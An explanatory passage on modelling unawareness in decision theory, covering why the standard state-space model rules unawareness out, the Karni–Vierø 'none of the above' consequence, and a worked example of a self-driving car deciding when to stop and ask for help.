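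- An agent that is unaware of a hazard doesn't know about it, and doesn't know that it doesn't know.
- An agent can never know that it is unaware of that particular hazard.
- An agent that is unaware of a hazard is also unaware of being unaware of it.

In the standard model, an agent can't be unaware of anything. Suppose it were unaware of some hazard. It would then also be unaware of its own unawareness, so it wouldn't know that it doesn't know about that unawareness. But no agent can ever know that it is unaware of a specific hazard, so the agent lacks this knowledge in every state of the world. Since an agent in the standard model knows whatever holds in every state, it would know that it doesn't know about its unawareness, which is a contradiction.

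Dropping the assumption that agents know whatever is true in every state helps very little. If an agent still knows everything that follows from what it knows, then being unaware of even one thing means it knows nothing. The theorem does not rule out models in which the agent's list of possibilities is less complete than the modeller's.

In Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's theory, an agent can allow for gaps in its list of possible consequences by adding one more, "none of the above", and giving it a probability and a value. If the agent later discovers something new, it adds it to the list without changing the relative odds of the possibilities it already knew.

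Suppose a car assigns a value of 1 to a safe trip and 0.9 to stopping to ask for help. It estimates that driving on has a 98 per cent chance of ending safely and a 2 per cent chance of consequences it can't describe. If it assigns those consequences a value of *u*, driving on is worth 0.98 + 0.02*u*, so it should ask for help whenever *u* is below −4. The car can make this choice without encoding any particular hazard, which answers part of the argument about unknown unknowns.

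However, having a reserve isn't enough to make the car ask at the right times. If the reserve is 2 per cent everywhere and the stakes are the same, the car either always asks or never does. The reserve has to rise in dangerous unfamiliar situations, so the car needs some signal that differs between those situations and ordinary ones. If two situations have the same representation, the car will reserve the same probability in both.
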